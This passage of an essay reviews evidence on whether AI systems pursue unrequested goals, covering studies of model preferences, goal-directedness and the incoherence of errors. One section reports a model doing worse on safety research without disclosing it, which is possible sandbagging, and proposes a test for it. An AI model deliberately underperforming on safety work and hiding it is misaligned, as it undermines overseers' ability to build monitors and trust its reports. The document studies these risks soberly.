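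Answering questions about outcomes is also different from trying to bring them about. A good novelist could consistently answer hundreds of questions as a greedy character would. Similarly, a larger model might answer more consistently because it is better at predicting what a particular kind of person would say. Mazeika and colleagues did find that models often chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility in more open-ended questions, but these were still questions. A more direct test of steering would give a model a chance to bring about an outcome it ranked highly while it worked on something else.

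### How hard do models try?

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They asked how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. This distinguishes a model that fails at a task because it lacks the ability from one that fails because it doesn't use the ability it has.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build a high tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only approximately. Measuring each block several times and averaging the results would help, but takes patience. The researchers tested the model on the parts of the task separately, predicted how well it could do if it used those abilities fully, and compared that with what it actually did. In simplified form,

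goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) ÷ (predicted score − score from random choices)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 10 centimetres high on average, and a model's separate abilities suggest that it could reach 30. If it reaches only 24, it has gained 14 of the possible 20 centimetres above the random average, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A less able model that could reach only 20, and did, would score 1, although its tower was lower.

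Models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fell short of full goal-directedness. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The measure can mislead, because a model that is good at each part of a task but bad at combining the parts would appear to lack effort.

The measure concerns goals that people assign. A model could score perfectly and still drop the tower as soon as its user asked for something else, so a perfect score wouldn't be evidence of the fixed goal that the argument for danger depends on. A low score is slightly reassuring about fixed goals, because a system that doesn't fully pursue an explicit goal in a simple task seems less likely to pursue a hidden one relentlessly. But a model could also score poorly because it was pursuing a different goal.

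### Consistent errors and messy ones

If a capable system had a goal its developers didn't intend, we might expect its mistakes to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent models' mistakes are in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same tasks, including science questions and programming problems, and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. For squared error, this gives

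error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a model should set a thermostat to 20°C but always sets it to 25°C. Its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. It looks like a system with the wrong target. Now suppose it chooses 18°C half the time and 26°C the other half. Its average is 22°C, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 16. Its incoherence is 16 ÷ (4 + 16), or 80%.

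Hägele and colleagues found that, in every task and model they measured, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were sometimes more coherent than smaller ones, especially on easy tasks, but in several settings they were less coherent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser one step at a time. As these networks got larger, they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect that failures of future AIs may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

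This is some evidence against the view that a capable system never wavers from its goal. High incoherence does not imply a lack of optimisation, though, because incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a better model cuts its squared bias from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2. Its total error falls from 20 to 3, so it hits its target much more reliably, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 67%.

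Long tasks tend to be hard, and people also make more erratic mistakes on hard tasks. Developers have strong reasons to make their agents less erratic, because a customer who wants an agent to run a project for a month has little use for one that strays from the task. The models in the study are also older than the one that wrote the October papers.

Hägele and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model might answer brief questions about outcomes very consistently but still act inconsistently over hundreds of steps. A dangerous world optimiser would need to be consistent in both its answers and its actions.

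### Aims that nobody requested

OpenAI has reported that one of its models performed worse on some safety research than on comparable work, without disclosing it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

This bears more directly on steering than a planned rhyme does, because the quality of the model's work depended on what the work was for. A system that ranked only answers to the task would be expected to do similar tasks equally well, whatever their purpose. A model might treat them differently to prevent the research from succeeding, which would make it a world optimiser, at least in a limited way. But it might instead have learned a general reluctance to do work that resembles forbidden requests, and done that work poorly when it should have refused openly. Such a habit could seriously damage safety research without any plan to influence the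 future.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the subject of the work the same and changing only its expected consequences. Suppose a model writes bad code for a monitoring system. Researchers could tell it that another team has already finished the system and that nobody will use the model's version. The model would then have less reason to write bad code if it was trying to prevent the monitoring, but any reluctance triggered by the subject should remain. The test would work only if the model believed the researchers.

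### Evidence about today's systems and claims about superintelligence

The evidence for superhuman search is much stronger than the evidence for unrequested steering. The October mathematics and the planned rhymes concern search, and they would look much the same in a system with no preferences about the world. The Sokoban network chooses actions for their effects, but only within a small box-pushing puzzle. The preference study measures how models rank outcomes and the goal-directedness study measures how well they pursue an assigned goal, so each covers one part of steering. Only the finding about safety research suggests that a leading model's behaviour depended on an aim nobody had given it, and the cause is still uncertain.

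We can't tell from today's systems whether a superintelligence must be a world optimiser. The October model shows that superhuman mathematics doesn't require acting in the world for long periods, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, including ones where people can't state the problem in a prompt or check the answer with a computer. Nor would finding stubborn goals in a thousand models prove that every possible design has them, since the same training method might have produced the goals in all of those models.

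The evidence is more useful for judging what people are likely to build, but even there it could soon be out of date. A laboratory that now rewards a model for proofs it can write in three hours might reward the next model for running a company for a year. That training would give the model many more chances to benefit from influencing people and keeping resources. Experiments on today's models would then be a poor guide to their successors, even if the architecture stayed the same.
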